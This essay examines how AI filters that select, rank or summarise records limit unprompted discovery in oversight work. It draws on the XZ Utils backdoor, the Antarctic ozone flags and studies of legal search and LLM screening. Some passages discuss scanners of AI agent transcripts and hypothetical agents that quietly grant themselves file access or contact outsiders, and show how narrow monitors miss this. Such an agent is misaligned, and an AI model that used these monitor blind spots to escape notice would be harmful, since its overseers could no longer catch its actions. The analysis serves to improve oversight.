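# AI Information Filtering and Unprompted Discovery in Oversight Work

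## Oversight work, AI filters and discoveries nobody asked for

Oversight work means checking what people, organisations or machines have done by examining the records they leave. Intelligence analysts examine intercepted messages and field reports, auditors examine ledgers and contracts, and AI safety researchers examine transcripts, the full logs of what an AI agent wrote, reasoned and did during a run. All of them have more material than they can read, so they increasingly use AI filters, which are AI systems that select, rank or summarise records before a person sees them.

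A filter needs a query, meaning the question, rubric or category list that defines what it selects. If an auditor asks for duplicate invoices and reads only those, they will miss any signs of a bribe elsewhere in the files, which they might have noticed by reading everything. Few experiments directly test whether reviewers who work this way stop noticing problems they did not ask about, and most of the evidence comes from related kinds of work.

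### The XZ Utils backdoor

One well-documented discovery of this kind involved no AI. On 29 March 2024, Andres Freund told a public security mailing list that someone had planted a backdoor in XZ Utils, a set of compression tools for Linux (*backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, 2024). The backdoor used the tools' library, liblzma, to compromise sshd, the program that lets administrators log in to a machine remotely. Anyone with the right key could have run commands on any affected computer. Nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages use XZ Utils, according to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), though when Freund reported the backdoor, the compromised versions had gone mostly into pre-release systems.

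Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the open-source database PostgreSQL, was testing a colleague's change to the database, not looking for backdoors. The change would speed up some operations, and he was trying to measure whether it slowed others by one or two per cent, he said on the podcast Oxide and Friends (2024). His results varied too much between runs, so he checked the list of running programs to see whether something else was disturbing the machine. sshd kept appearing, using a fair amount of processor time. The machine was open to the internet, so strangers' programs were constantly guessing at logins, but those guesses used wrong usernames and should have failed using almost no processor time. He ran a profiler, a tool that attributes processor time to named functions. It traced the time to code it could not name in liblzma, a compression library, although a failed login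 has no reason to compress anything.

Freund first noticed unexplained processor use, though many retellings say he noticed that his logins took half a second too long. He corrected this account on The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *Behind the Scenes of the XZ vuln* (2024). The delay was real (his disclosure gives 0.299 seconds before the backdoor and 0.807 after), but he measured it later and used it as a quick way to tell whether the backdoor was active.

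About a month earlier, automated tests of PostgreSQL had begun to produce memory errors after a routine package update. Freund looked into them but could not work through the tangled build scripts in the time he had, so he suppressed the warning and hoped the next version would fix it. He doubts he would have investigated the processor use in March if he had not vaguely remembered those errors.

Regular checks missed the backdoor partly because the attacker had hidden it from most of them. The line that activated it was in the packaged source archives that distributions download but not in the public code repository, so anyone who built the library from the repository, as Freund did at first, got a clean copy. The malicious code itself was in files that looked like test data for the compression tools. The script acted only when someone was building a Debian or RPM package, and the backdoor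 switched itself off when someone started sshd from an ordinary terminal. Reviewers of the project's history also had little evidence to notice, because *Wolves in the Repository* (2025) finds malicious code in only eight commits (recorded changes), amid a long run of normal development work. The memory-checking tool did raise an alarm, but people took it for a sign of a programming mistake, which is what the tool is meant to find. As far as these accounts show, nobody was checking how much processor time a failed login should take.

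An AI system can find this backdoor when someone asks it to. In *Binary Diff Summarization using Large Language Models* (2025), researchers compiled a clean and a compromised version of the library, had GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 mini summarise the differences, and then asked each model whether the changes were malicious. GPT-5 classified them as malicious using either model's summaries. GPT-5 mini did the same using GPT-5's summaries, but classified the changes as benign using its own. The result is useful for building malware checks, but it is weak evidence of unprompted discovery. The question already named the kind of problem, and the case was so famous by 2025 that it was quite possibly in the models' training data.

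### Unprompted discovery and the prepared observer

An anomaly is something unusual in the records that may signal a problem. Unprompted discovery is noticing an anomaly that nobody had queried for. A virus scanner that matches a file against a list of known malware makes no unprompted discovery, however valuable the match, because somebody had already listed what to look for. Freund made an unprompted discovery when he found a backdoor while investigating benchmark noise.

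Unprompted discovery turns up familiar problems in places where nobody thought to look. Security engineers already knew that backdoors existed, for example. It is also the only way to find an unknown risk for the first time, because an unknown risk is a kind of problem that nobody has yet described well enough to search for.

Freund attributes the discovery partly to luck. Posting on Mastodon as AndresFreundTec, he wrote that he had "accidentally found a security issue while benchmarking postgres changes". On the Linux news site LWN, as andresfreund (2024), in *A backdoor in xz*, he added that it "required a lot of coincidences". He happened to need an idle machine, and he had switched off a processor feature that would have made the spikes shorter. The attackers seem to have been in a hurry, because another project was about to remove the link between sshd and liblzma, and their elaborate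 disguise made the code slow. These coincidences exposed the signal, but Freund still had to find it strange and spend several days investigating it when he had other work to do.

Horace Walpole used the word "serendipity" in 1754 for discoveries, made by accident and sagacity, of things the discoverer was not looking for. Yaqub (2016), in *Serendipity*, sorted well over a hundred reported cases from the archive of the sociologist Robert Merton by whether the person was searching with a defined problem in mind and whether the discovery solved that problem or a different one. Freund was working on one problem and solved another, which Yaqub calls the Walpolian type. Busch (2022), in *Towards a theory of serendipity*, treats surprise, value and agency as the conditions that distinguish serendipity from related concepts. Agency separates it from plain luck, since a lottery winner does not have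 to understand anything to win.

Louis Pasteur said that chance favours only the prepared mind, and Yaqub gives good examples. In 1912, some 500 people heard a lecture at which Ramsay showed newly discovered gases glowing under an electric charge, but only Georges Claude saw that they could be used for commercial lighting. Habits of observation matter as well as talent. The nurse who noticed that jaundiced babies near a sunny window recovered faster worked in a hospital, where staff watch patients closely and report what they see.

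It is less clear what preparation consists of, and nearly all the evidence is anecdotal. One exception is a natural experiment from the 1980s, when a new cataloguing standard made North American university libraries move certain journals to different shelves. The *Journal of the American Medical Association*, for instance, moved from "A" to "J", where it sat beside different journals. *Serendipity in Science* (Nahm, Murciano-Goroff and colleagues, 2023) followed 523,511 scientists at 115 universities through the change. Those who were more open to unfamiliar ideas began to cite newer and less familiar work, and their papers became more innovative relative to those of less open colleagues. Scientists with deep experience in one area relied more on old, familiar references, probably because the journals they wanted had become harder to find. Depth of experience made no significant difference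 to how innovative their papers were.

Citing an unexpected article is very different from spotting a fraud, so this finding applies to oversight only by analogy. Still, it separates coming across something unexpected from having the qualities of mind to use it, a distinction the anecdotes blur. The scientists had to come across the unfamiliar journal before those qualities could help them, and many who did made no use of it. Freund's account fits reasonably well. When asked for advice, he recommended curiosity about anomalies and experience across several layers of a system, which is breadth more than depth.

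### What an AI filter does

The raw record is the original document, ledger entry, image or transcript, before any filtering. An AI filter can affect what a person sees of the records in three ways. It can select, passing on some records and holding back the rest (the rejected records). It can rank, putting the records it scores highest first, which has much the same effect as selecting if the reader stops after the first page. Or it can summarise, replacing a long record with a short text. Most products combine all three, and a user may not be able to tell which one removed a given detail.

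For an intelligence analyst, the filter might search a collection of intercepts for mentions of a weapons programme, put the most relevant first and condense each to a paragraph. The US Central Intelligence Agency plans to have AI "co-workers" in all its analytic platforms within two years, its deputy director says in Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026). In DiMolfetta's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (2026), the National Security Agency's cybersecurity chief says he expects tasks that take days or weeks to go "much faster". Pfaff (2026), in *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, considers sensemaking, which includes detecting patterns and forming hypotheses, central to analysis. Faster filtering is useful, but it comes at a stage when the analyst may not yet have formed the hypothesis that the query would need to include.

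An auditor might have a model score every payment in a ledger for signs of fraud, then test the few hundred highest-scoring payments and read summaries of the contracts behind them. A safety researcher with thousands of transcripts might run a scanner, an automated check (often a language model) that labels or flags transcripts. If the scanner checks whether the agent deceived its user, the researcher opens the flagged transcripts and may never see one in which the agent was honest throughout but quietly gave itself access to files it did not need.

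In a 2026 webinar poll of 743 audit professionals by the research firm Gartner (2026), 93% reported some use of AI, but that figure is a poor measure of filtering. Sixty per cent used AI to draft audit issues, ratings or reports, and only 30% used it for audit testing, the stage at which auditors examine the evidence. The Internal Audit Foundation's *New Survey from The IIA and AuditBoard Report Reveals Growing Awareness* (2026) reports higher use in fieldwork, with 19% of 373 North American respondents using AI extensively and 39% occasionally. The two surveys had different respondents and questions, and neither asked how many raw records auditors still read.

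### How filters and their users miss things

Recall is the share of all relevant records that a search or filter finds. If a ledger contains 200 duplicate invoices and the filter finds 180, its recall is 90%. The query defines which records are relevant. Evidence of a bribe is not among the 200, so recall stays at 90% whether the filter passes on all of that evidence or none. A team can therefore measure excellent recall without learning anything about what its filter misses outside the query.

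Prevalence is the share of records that contain a given problem. For example, three sabotaged runs in 10,000 transcripts is a prevalence of 0.03%. Rare problems are hard to catch by reading a few records, and people also get worse at noticing problems they rarely see. The prevalence of a problem nobody has thought of is unknown.

The remaining terms concern the person. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of checking for oneself. It can lead to an omission error, which is missing a problem because the aid did not point to it. A cue is a mark or alert that directs a person's attention, such as the red line a spellchecker puts under a misspelt word. A writer who types "form" for "from" gets no red line, and if she has come to trust the lines, she may send the letter without noticing the mistake. This differs from a failure of recall, in which the record never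 reaches the person, because the writer had the whole text in front of her. Passing on more records therefore does not help a reader who looks only at the marks.

### The four steps, and what to compare them with

For an unexpected problem to come to anything, four things have to happen:

1. A record containing the anomaly reaches the reviewer.
2. If the reviewer gets a summary, some trace of the anomaly survives in it.
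3. The reviewer notices the trace and finds it odd.
4. Someone acts, by investigating or by telling a person who will.

A failure at any one of the four steps loses the discovery, so the chance of passing all four is lower than the chance of passing the weakest. The XZ case shows that the loss can come late. In February the memory error reached Freund, the report preserved it, and he noticed it and thought it strange, but he ran out of time and silenced the warning. In March much the same evidence, in a different form, passed all four steps.

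An AI filter could do harm at each of these steps, but how much depends on what it is compared with. Almost any filter looks bad next to a careful expert who reads every raw record, but hardly anyone employs such a person. The Internal Audit Foundation's *Internal Audit Is Being Asked to Do More With Less* (2026) reports that the share of internal audit functions with budget cuts rose from 11% to 19% between 2024 and 2025, and the share with staff cuts from 11% to 18%. About 86% of chief audit executives also oversee at least one area besides audit. People in that position take samples, skim and stop early. In the XZ Utils case, too, anyone could have read the compromised archive once it became public on 24 February, but nearly five weeks passed before Freund's message.

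The results of using an AI filter should be compared with what overworked people would have found without AI. If nobody would ever have opened the rejected records, holding them back loses nothing, and reviewers might use the hours saved to follow up something strange. But people who skim do see things they did not choose to look for, as the scientists did on their way to a moved journal, and a filter that delivers only answers may prevent that. A fair test would give two groups of reviewers the same records and the same hours, give only one group the filter, and count the real problems each group found without being asked to look for them.

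## Why a filter built for one question loses the answers to others

Suppose an AI filter reads the transcript of an agent's run and returns one line, "The agent finished its task." If that is true, it fully answers a reviewer who asked whether the agent finished. But the reviewer can't tell from it whether the agent also emailed someone outside the company. Three ideas from information theory explain when a summary is certain to lose such a fact and when it only might.

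### What a summary can keep

Let X be the raw record (here the transcript) and S the filter's summary of it. Let Y be whether the agent finished its task, which the reviewer asked about, and Z whether the agent contacted an outsider, which nobody asked about. The mutual information I(A; B) is the average number of bits by which learning A reduces uncertainty about B. It is zero if A and B are independent. The answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds carries one bit of information.

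The data-processing inequality applies whenever the filter learns about Z only by reading X:

I(S; Z) ≤ I(X; Z)

A summary cannot contain more information about outside contact than the transcript it was made from. Achille and Soatto (2017) explain in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations* that processing a record cannot add information about what happened. Reading the summary is another step of processing, so even a brilliant analyst cannot recover what a bad summary left out without going back to the transcript or finding another source.

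A summary S of a record X is sufficient for Y if it keeps all the information X contains about Y, so that I(S; Y) = I(X; Y). A statistician who wants to know how biased a coin is can reduce a list of 1,000 tosses to the number of heads. This count is sufficient as long as all the tosses came from one coin and did not influence each other. If somebody swapped the coin halfway through, the full list might reveal it, but the count would not. The assumptions behind a query often exclude unknown risks, just as the assumption of a single coin excludes the swap.

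Achille and Soatto also give an upper limit on how much a sufficient summary can contain about an unrelated matter. If Z is independent of Y, then

I(S; Z) ≤ I(S; X) − I(X; Y)

I(S; X) is the information the summary preserves about the transcript, and I(X; Y) is the information needed to answer the question. The difference is the room left for other information. If half of all agents finish their tasks and the transcript always shows whether they did, a summary consisting only of "finished" or "not finished" preserves one bit. Answering the question takes that whole bit, so there is no room for Z. A paragraph that preserves 300 bits has room for 299 bits about other things, but the formula doesn't require any of them to be about outside contact.

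Achille and Soatto call a sufficient summary minimal if it keeps as little of the record as possible, and they prove that such a summary is as insensitive as it can be to everything unrelated to the question. They want this property because a program that recognises objects should ignore rotation and partial obstruction. In an audit, a summary with the same property might omit evidence of a bribe because the bribe is unrelated to the question.

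Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, turned the trade-off between brevity and relevance into a formula. The best summarising rule is the one that minimises

L = I(S; X) − β I(S; Y)

The best summary is the one that minimizes L. The first term raises L for every bit of the record that the summary preserves, and the second lowers it for every bit about the question. The number β sets how much each relevant bit lowers L. At β = 0 the best summary is the same empty text for every record, and as β grows the best summary becomes more detailed. Z is not in the formula, so a bit that concerns only Z raises L, and the best summary leaves it out. Tishby and colleagues stress that "relevant" has no meaning until someone chooses Y. A written transcript of a phone call takes far fewer bits than the recording and keeps all the words, but it is a poor summary for an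 analyst who needs to identify the speaker by voice.

Language models do not exactly minimise this formula when they summarise, and their summaries usually include some details that nobody requested. The theory shows that a summary can be perfect for Y and worthless for Z, and that pressure to be brief pushes summaries towards that outcome. How much real summaries omit has to be measured.

Dropping rare problems barely reduces the average amount of information a filter keeps. If 5 transcripts in 10,000 contain contact with an outsider, knowing whether a transcript contains such contact provides only about 0.006 bits on average, because the answer is almost always no. In *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design*, He, Narayan and colleagues (2025) propose judging summarising models by the mutual information between a text and its summary, given the query. This is a sensible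 measure of general quality, but a model could omit whether contact occurred from all 10,000 summaries and score almost the same.

### A test inside language models

Engineers have run into this loss while trying to save computer memory. As a language model reads a text, it stores numerical data about each token (a word or part of a word) in a key-value cache, which it uses when writing an answer. *KVzip* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that the cache for 120,000 tokens takes about 33 gigabytes in one medium-sized model. Many methods therefore delete the data that seem least important for the question at hand.

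Kim and colleagues tested one such method, SnapKV, on passages that each came with several ordinary reading-comprehension questions. Accuracy stayed high when the model reread the passage and compressed its notes afresh for every question, but fell significantly when it compressed its notes for the first question and reused them for the rest. In tests with several questions per text, methods of this type lost accuracy even when they kept 90% of the notes.

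This comparison isolates the cause well because only the question changed, while the model, passage and compression method stayed the same. It is weaker evidence about oversight because the reader was a fairly small language model and no person took part.

Kim and colleagues also found a way to avoid most of the loss. Without reference to any question, they had the model repeat the whole text and kept the notes it relied on most to do so. This shrank the cache to between a third and a quarter of its size and barely affected the answers to varied questions. Mild compression can evidently serve questions nobody has asked yet. But a 200-word summary of a 50,000-word transcript is 1/250 of the length, so it cannot preserve enough to reconstruct the transcript.

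Designers also have a good reason to build filters around a question. *Fundamental Limits of Prompt Compression* (2024) compares two versions of a tool that shortens text for language models, one that takes the query into account and one that ignores it, and the first does better. A team that filters without a query to protect unprompted discovery will probably get worse answers to the questions it does have.

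### When a filter still finds more

A filter can lose most unexpected problems and still leave a team better off. The four steps from record to action give a simple formula for the expected number of discoveries, D:

D = K × r × s × n × a

K is the number of anomalies in the records. For each anomaly, r is the chance that its record reaches the reviewer, s the chance that a trace survives in the version the reviewer sees, n the chance that the reviewer notices it, and a the chance that someone acts on it. Each chance is conditional on the earlier steps succeeding.

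In a hypothetical set of 10,000 transcripts, 5 contain an anomaly that no query covers. Without a filter, a team has time to read 200 raw transcripts chosen at random, so each anomaly has a 2% chance of reaching a reviewer. Reviewers notice 60% of the anomalies they see, and someone always acts on the ones they notice. The team can expect 5 × 0.02 × 0.6 = 0.06 discoveries, or about one discovery per 17 batches of this size.

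Now suppose the team's filter passes on 10% of such anomalies with their traces intact, and reviewers notice only 30% of those, perhaps because they are concentrating on the query. The team can expect 5 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.15 discoveries per batch, or about one every seven batches. That is two and a half times as many as in the previous case, even though the reviewers are half as observant.

The break-even pass rate is the value of r at which the two methods find equally many anomalies. Setting 5 × r × 0.3 equal to 0.06 gives r = 4%. The number of anomalies cancels out, so a team can compare the two methods without knowing how many unexpected problems there are. It does need to know the other numbers, and the ones used here are invented. The result is sensitive to them:

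| Change to the example | Discoveries from raw reading | Discoveries with the filter | Break-even pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.06 | 0.15 | 4% |
| Without the filter, the team would have read 1,000 transcripts | 0.30 | 0.15 | 20% |
| Summaries lose half of the traces | 0.06 | 0.075 | 8% |
| Reviewers using the filter notice 10% | 0.06 | 0.05 | 12% |

The most doubtful assumption is the 10% pass rate. The filter passes on an anomaly unrelated to the query about as often as any other record, so to pass on 10% of such anomalies it must pass on about 1,000 transcripts. The team must then review all of them in the time it would have spent on 200 raw ones, which may be realistic if it is reading short summaries. If the filter passes on only 200 transcripts, the pass rate is 2% and the team can expect 0.03 discoveries, half as many as from raw reading. To break even, the filter must pass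 on 400 transcripts, or 4%, because reviewers who notice half as much have to see twice as many.

Many anomalies are not independent of the query. An agent that deceives its user may also be more likely to contact outsiders, so a search for deception would find some of those contacts. A search for failed tasks would miss every problem in a successful run. An average pass rate of 10% could therefore describe a filter that passes every case of one kind of problem and none of nine equally common kinds. The formula gives the same result for this filter as for one that passes a tenth of each kind. Over many batches, however, a team that relies on the first filter will never see nine of the kinds, while a team that reads at random will eventually find all ten.

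### The Antarctic ozone hole

The best-known story about a filter hiding a discovery comes from atmospheric science, and the popular version is wrong. In May 1985, Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin reported in *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction* that springtime ozone over Antarctica had fallen considerably. They used ground measurements, although NASA's Nimbus-7 satellite had been measuring ozone worldwide since 1978. A teaching text, Lawrence Hall of Science's *OZ6. The Loss of ’84 and the Surprise of ’85*, says NASA had not reported the loss because its scientists had instructed the computer to ignore readings outside the expected range. In other versions, the software deleted those readings.

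Richard McPeters, who headed NASA's Ozone Processing Team, denied that the software ever threw data out in a letter printed in the IMS Bulletin's *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (1990). He wrote that it flagged readings below 180 Dobson units, equal to a 1.8-millimetre layer of pure ozone, as possible errors because nobody had reported a reliable measurement that low before 1983. He blamed the myth on a colleague who had not been directly involved in the processing and gave a wrong answer on the television programme *NOVA*.

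Bhartia and McPeters (2018), in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole*, explain that very low readings caused trouble because the software could not reliably process values far outside the range of 200 to 650 units. That range came from the 21 standard profiles it used to estimate ozone, each a typical pattern of ozone at different heights.

Processing ran about nine months late, so the team reached the October 1983 data only in mid-1984, when the number of flags jumped. Bhartia and McPeters say that staff found the problem within hours and first suspected the satellite, which was well past its one-year design life. The team then checked the satellite's readings against the ground station at the South Pole, which had reported a normal 300 units. That figure was wrong because the station had measured at the wrong wavelengths, but nobody knew this yet. New data from the station in October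 1984 agreed with the satellite, and in December the team submitted a summary of its findings to a conference in Prague. The conference took place in August 1985, three months after Farman and colleagues published.

McPeters and Bhartia were defending their own team, and Farman remembered things differently. A reader's comment under an article by Gavin (2017), *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?*, quotes an interview in which Farman said that the software had flagged about 70% of the October data and nobody was looking, but agreed that NASA had not deleted anything. The conference submission supports the team's claim that it knew before May 1985. The evidence for how quickly the team noticed the flags is mainly its members' own recollection.

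The flag showed only whether a reading was within the range the software could handle, so it looked the same for a broken sensor and a real hole. Nobody could have mapped the hole from the flags alone. The team could map it because it had kept the raw measurements and could reprocess them with profiles extended to lower values. It knew to look because it tracked how many readings the software was flagging. Most of the delay came afterwards, while the team tried to work out whether the readings were real.

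### Telling the filter to report anything odd

Telling the filter to report anything odd reduces the problem, because it replaces a narrow Y with a much broader one. *TaskPress* (Park and Hwang, 2026) illustrates the difference with a scene from a murder mystery. A model that compresses its notes for the question "What did Lady Eleanor hide?" keeps the arsenic bottle but may lose Doctor Black's argument with the victim. A model told to track physical evidence, suspicious behaviour and alibis keeps both.

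In the same scene, a butler serves tea. The broader instructions give the model little reason to keep that sentence, though it could matter a great deal once someone asks how the arsenic reached the victim. *Visual Representations* (2014) states that if nothing is known about the task, the only optimal representation is one that stores all the data, because the task could concern a single pixel. Any shorter representation suits some questions better than others, and a filter that looks for oddities favours whatever departs from its model of normal.

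The ozone case shows how much depends on that model. NASA's software compared each reading with a fixed limit, and McPeters writes that the hole was not deep enough to cross it until 1983. Satellites had recorded values of around 200 units over Antarctica since 1970, so another one was unremarkable. Shanklin, commenting under Gavin's article, says he plotted the lowest spring values over many years, which convinced Farman that something was happening. The decline was unusual for the station well before any single reading crossed NASA's limit.

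A language model can represent what is normal in far more detail than a range of numbers can, so it may flag many things that nobody thought to list. It will also flag harmless ones. If it marks 10% of about 10,000 ordinary transcripts as odd, reviewers have to read about 1,000 false alarms to find five real anomalies. They can ask for only the oddities that matter, but then somebody has to specify what matters.

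Normal behavior also varies from place to place. Without Freund's knowledge of how little processor time a failed login should take, a filter could process the same measurements and report nothing. If a third of a company's agents already contact outsiders, a filter that learns what is normal from their transcripts has no basis for flagging this unless someone has specified that agents should not do it.

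## Search and ranking: which records reach the reviewer

Whether a record reaches the reviewer depends on the wording of the query and how highly the filter ranks the record. Reviewers see only the records that reach them, so they have difficulty judging how many were left out.

### A legal search that seemed to work

Blair and Maron (1985), in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, measured how many relevant documents searches missed even when users were satisfied with them. They studied the defence team in a large corporate lawsuit, which kept just under 40,000 documents (about 350,000 pages) in STAIRS, an IBM system that searched for words and combinations of words. The two main defence lawyers wrote 51 requests for information, and two paralegals who knew the case turned these into queries. The lawyers said they needed at least 75% of the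 relevant documents on each request. Each search continued, with as many revisions as the lawyer wanted, until the lawyer stated in writing that he or she was satisfied.

Blair and Maron then looked for relevant documents that the searches had missed. They drew random samples from parts of the collection that seemed likely to contain some. The lawyers judged these samples without knowing that they were not search results. Over the 40 requests used for the measurement, average recall was 20%. The best search found 78.7% of the relevant documents and the worst 2.8%. These figures are upper limits, because the unsampled parts of the collection may have contained more relevant documents.

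The lawyers were not careless. When Blair and Maron gave them some of the same documents several times, their judgements were almost perfectly consistent. They could recognise an important document when they saw it, but nobody can list from memory the important documents in 350,000 pages. On average, 79% of the documents in a set of results were relevant, so the results looked good, but the lawyers could not tell from them how many relevant documents were missing.

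Most of the misses occurred because the documents used different words from the queries. One request concerned an accident, and the paralegals searched for "accident" together with relevant names. People who wrote critically about the event called it an accident, but those personally involved, and perhaps to blame, tended to write about an "unfortunate situation" or a "difficulty". The query therefore worked worst on documents by the people with most to hide, which is a serious weakness in an audit. Blair and Maron found four other names for one technical term, "trap correction", including "Roman circle method" and "air truck". They spent more than 40 hours on this search and stopped only because they ran out of time.

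Narrowing a query makes it miss more relevant documents. Some single words matched over 10,000 documents, so the paralegals added more words that a document also had to contain. The searcher has to think of each word, and the relevant document has to use it. If each of these chances is 70% and they are all independent, a query with five required words finds 0.7^10 of the relevant documents, or about 3%. Assuming independence makes this estimate too low, since documents on one subject tend to share words. The lawyers also did better than 3% by pooling the results of many queries.

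Salton (1986) replied that better weighting of search terms might have improved the results, though he accepted that STAIRS was typical of systems at the time. Current systems can search by meaning, so a query about an accident can also find records that call it an "unfortunate situation". That solves much of the vocabulary problem, but users still can't judge recall from their results. The lawyers knew what they wanted in all 51 requests, and the study did not measure what they might have noticed by reading more widely.

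### Queries that lean towards an answer

People often choose search terms that favour the answer they expect. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies with nearly 10,000 participants. In one, 768 people stated their beliefs about six topics, such as caffeine and nuclear energy, and then the search term they would use to learn more. Depending on the topic, between 9% and 34% of the terms leaned towards one answer. The direction tended to match what the person already believed, although the correlations were weak (0.13 to 0.24). Few people seem to do this on purpose. In the studies that asked, only 5% to 11% of participants said they had chosen a term to confirm their belief.

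Leung and Urminsky randomly assigned people search terms. Those who searched Google for "nuclear energy is good" ended up with views 1.39 standard deviations more favourable than those who searched for "nuclear energy is bad". For crime rates, the difference was only 0.29. When everyone saw the same results under different search terms, their beliefs did not differ, so the search results caused the effect, not the wording of the assignment. The effect also appeared with answers from ChatGPT 3.5, even though those answers acknowledged the opposing view.

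Asking users to be more careful helped only a little. A second search made no detectable difference in a small study of 130 people. In another study, participants searched for either the benefits or the risks of caffeine. The two groups' beliefs differed by 0.87 points on a seven-point scale when participants first considered how the opposite search might have changed their beliefs, and by 1.67 points when they considered it only afterwards.

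Broadening search results can change what people believe. Leung and Urminsky built a search engine that alternated between results for the user's own term and results for "caffeine health risks and benefits". Its users came away with more positive beliefs about caffeine than users who saw only results for their own term. A chatbot instructed to cover several perspectives also shifted beliefs compared with one instructed to give the most relevant answer. In both cases, people rated the broader results just as useful and relevant. This is encouraging for anyone designing an AI filter, because the usual reason for narrow results is that users want relevance.

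The evidence applies only partly to oversight. The participants were mostly members of the public looking up everyday topics, and the studies measured whether their beliefs changed, not whether they noticed anything unexpected. Broadening also relied on a distinction somebody had already made, between risks and benefits. An auditor searching for signs that a supplier overcharged could broaden the query to cover everything about the supplier's prices. That might turn up suspiciously low prices, but not an email showing that the supplier's director is married to the purchasing manager.

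### Language models as screeners

Systematic reviews offer a better test of current AI filters. A systematic review gathers all the research on a question, so its authors may have to check thousands of titles and abstracts against written inclusion criteria. As in an audit, few of the records are relevant, and missing one is usually worse than reading an extra one. Researchers can also compare a model's choices with those people have already made.

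*Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (Huotala, Kuutila and Mäntylä, 2026) tested language models on 34,528 papers from software engineering reviews, 4,197 of which the original reviewers had included. Results varied more by review than by model. DeepSeek V4 Pro missed 53% of the included papers and Qwen 3.6 Plus missed 48%, while seven older models had missed 47% on average. When eight newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, were tested on a 5% sample, the average score rose only from 0.347 to 0.365, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

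Reported results are much better for medical reviews. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* tested otto-SR, a system that found 96.7% of relevant articles, compared with 81.7% for the usual pair of human screeners. In two days, it reproduced and updated 12 reviews from the Cochrane Library, a leading collection of medical reviews, and found 114 eligible studies where the original reviews had found 64. Some of the extra studies may have appeared after the original reviews. In most of the 12 reviews, the system did not wrongly exclude any studies.

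In *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles*, the best combinations of model and prompt found between 75.6% and 100% of the relevant records among 119,695. But only 0.4% to 9.6% of the records they selected were relevant, so at the low end a person would have to check about 250 records for each relevant one.

Part of the gap between the two fields probably comes from the criteria. It is fairly easy to tell from an abstract whether a trial enrolled children with a certain fracture, but harder to tell whether a paper concerns "participation" in a software project. Some criteria in the software reviews can't be checked from an abstract at all. The software benchmark also treats the original reviewers' choices as correct, so a model loses marks for including a good paper they overlooked.

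In *Using a large language model as a third reviewer* (Vivekanantha, Son and colleagues, 2026), two people and GPT-5 screened the full texts of 251 orthopaedic papers, and a senior researcher settled disagreements. GPT-5 found one eligible study that both people had missed and wrongly excluded two. The two people disagreed on seven papers, and GPT-5's choice matched the senior researcher's decision on all seven. This is impressive for less than six dollars of computing. But GPT-5 had also chosen the 251 papers from more than 4,000 abstracts, so the results leave out any eligible papers it wrongly rejected at that stage.

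*Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* (Mäntylä, Matsubara and colleagues, 2026) examined every disagreement between people and models in six software engineering reviews. The models were mostly two cheap ones, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini. The paper classed 49 disagreements as lost evidence. In 45 of these, a model had rejected a paper that people kept, and in the other four, the model had found a relevant paper that people had missed. Two researchers had passed over one of those four, a paper about time pressure and improvisation in a software team, even though the review was about time pressure.

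The reasons for the 45 rejections matter more for unprompted discovery than the number does. One model rejected a study done at Volvo Trucks on the grounds that the company was not part of the software industry. Models also rejected papers that touched on the topic without making it their main focus. People tended to keep such papers to read in full, in case they turned out to be more interesting than their abstracts. A reviewer who opens a doubtful record also sees whatever else is in it.

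In *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening* (2026), people who read only what the model passed on would have missed 8.82% of the relevant studies and read 13.62% of the irrelevant ones. For finding relevant studies, this is far better than reading a random seventh of them all. But a study that is interesting for reasons unrelated to the screening criteria has only about a 14% chance of getting through, roughly the same as in a random sample of that size.

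### How ranking can starve a category of data

A screening model with fixed criteria makes the same kind of mistake every time. A ranking system that engineers retrain on its users' behaviour can make its mistakes permanent, through a loop with four steps:

1. The model predicts how relevant each record is.
2. The system lists the records in order of predicted relevance, and reviewers open as many from the top as they have time for.
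3. The system logs what they clicked on and whether they marked it relevant.
4. Engineers retrain the model on this log, and the new model predicts relevance for the next batch.

The log contains no judgements about records that nobody opened. Suppose an audit team is looking for duplicate payments among supplier invoices and staff expense claims, and that 5% of each are duplicates. As a pilot, the team opens 50 of each and finds three duplicates among the invoices and one among the claims. The low count among the claims is due to chance, as a sample of 50 will include no more than one duplicate about 28% of the time. From then on, the filter puts whichever type has the higher estimated duplicate rate at the top, and the team opens 100 records a week.

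| | Invoices opened so far | Estimated duplicate rate, invoices | Claims opened so far | Estimated duplicate rate, claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the pilot | 50 | 6.0% | 50 | 2.0% |
| After week 1 | 150 | 5.3% | 50 | 2.0% |
| After week 10 | 1,050 | 5.0% | 50 | 2.0% |

The team's estimate for invoices started too high, and the team corrected it by opening more of them. But because the estimate for claims started too low, the team never opened another claim and so never corrected it. The estimate would stay at 2% even if the true rate among claims rose to 20%.

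The team finds about five duplicates a week, as many as it would by dividing its time equally, so it would have no reason to suspect a problem. But it loses any chance of noticing something else in the expense claims, such as a manager who approves her own travel.

Labels can have a similar effect among the records people do open. If a reviewer notices something odd about an invoice, reports it to a colleague, and then correctly marks the invoice as "not a duplicate", the next model will rank similar invoices lower.

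Real ranking systems are less crude than this example because they score individual records on many features, so a strange expense claim could outrank a dull invoice. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2018) studied a weaker loop in which the neglected category still gets some attention. They imagined an urn of balls in two colours, one for each neighbourhood in a town. Each day somebody draws a ball, police patrol the matching neighbourhood, and the ball goes back. If the police discover a crime, a second ball of that colour goes in too, which makes future patrols there more likely.

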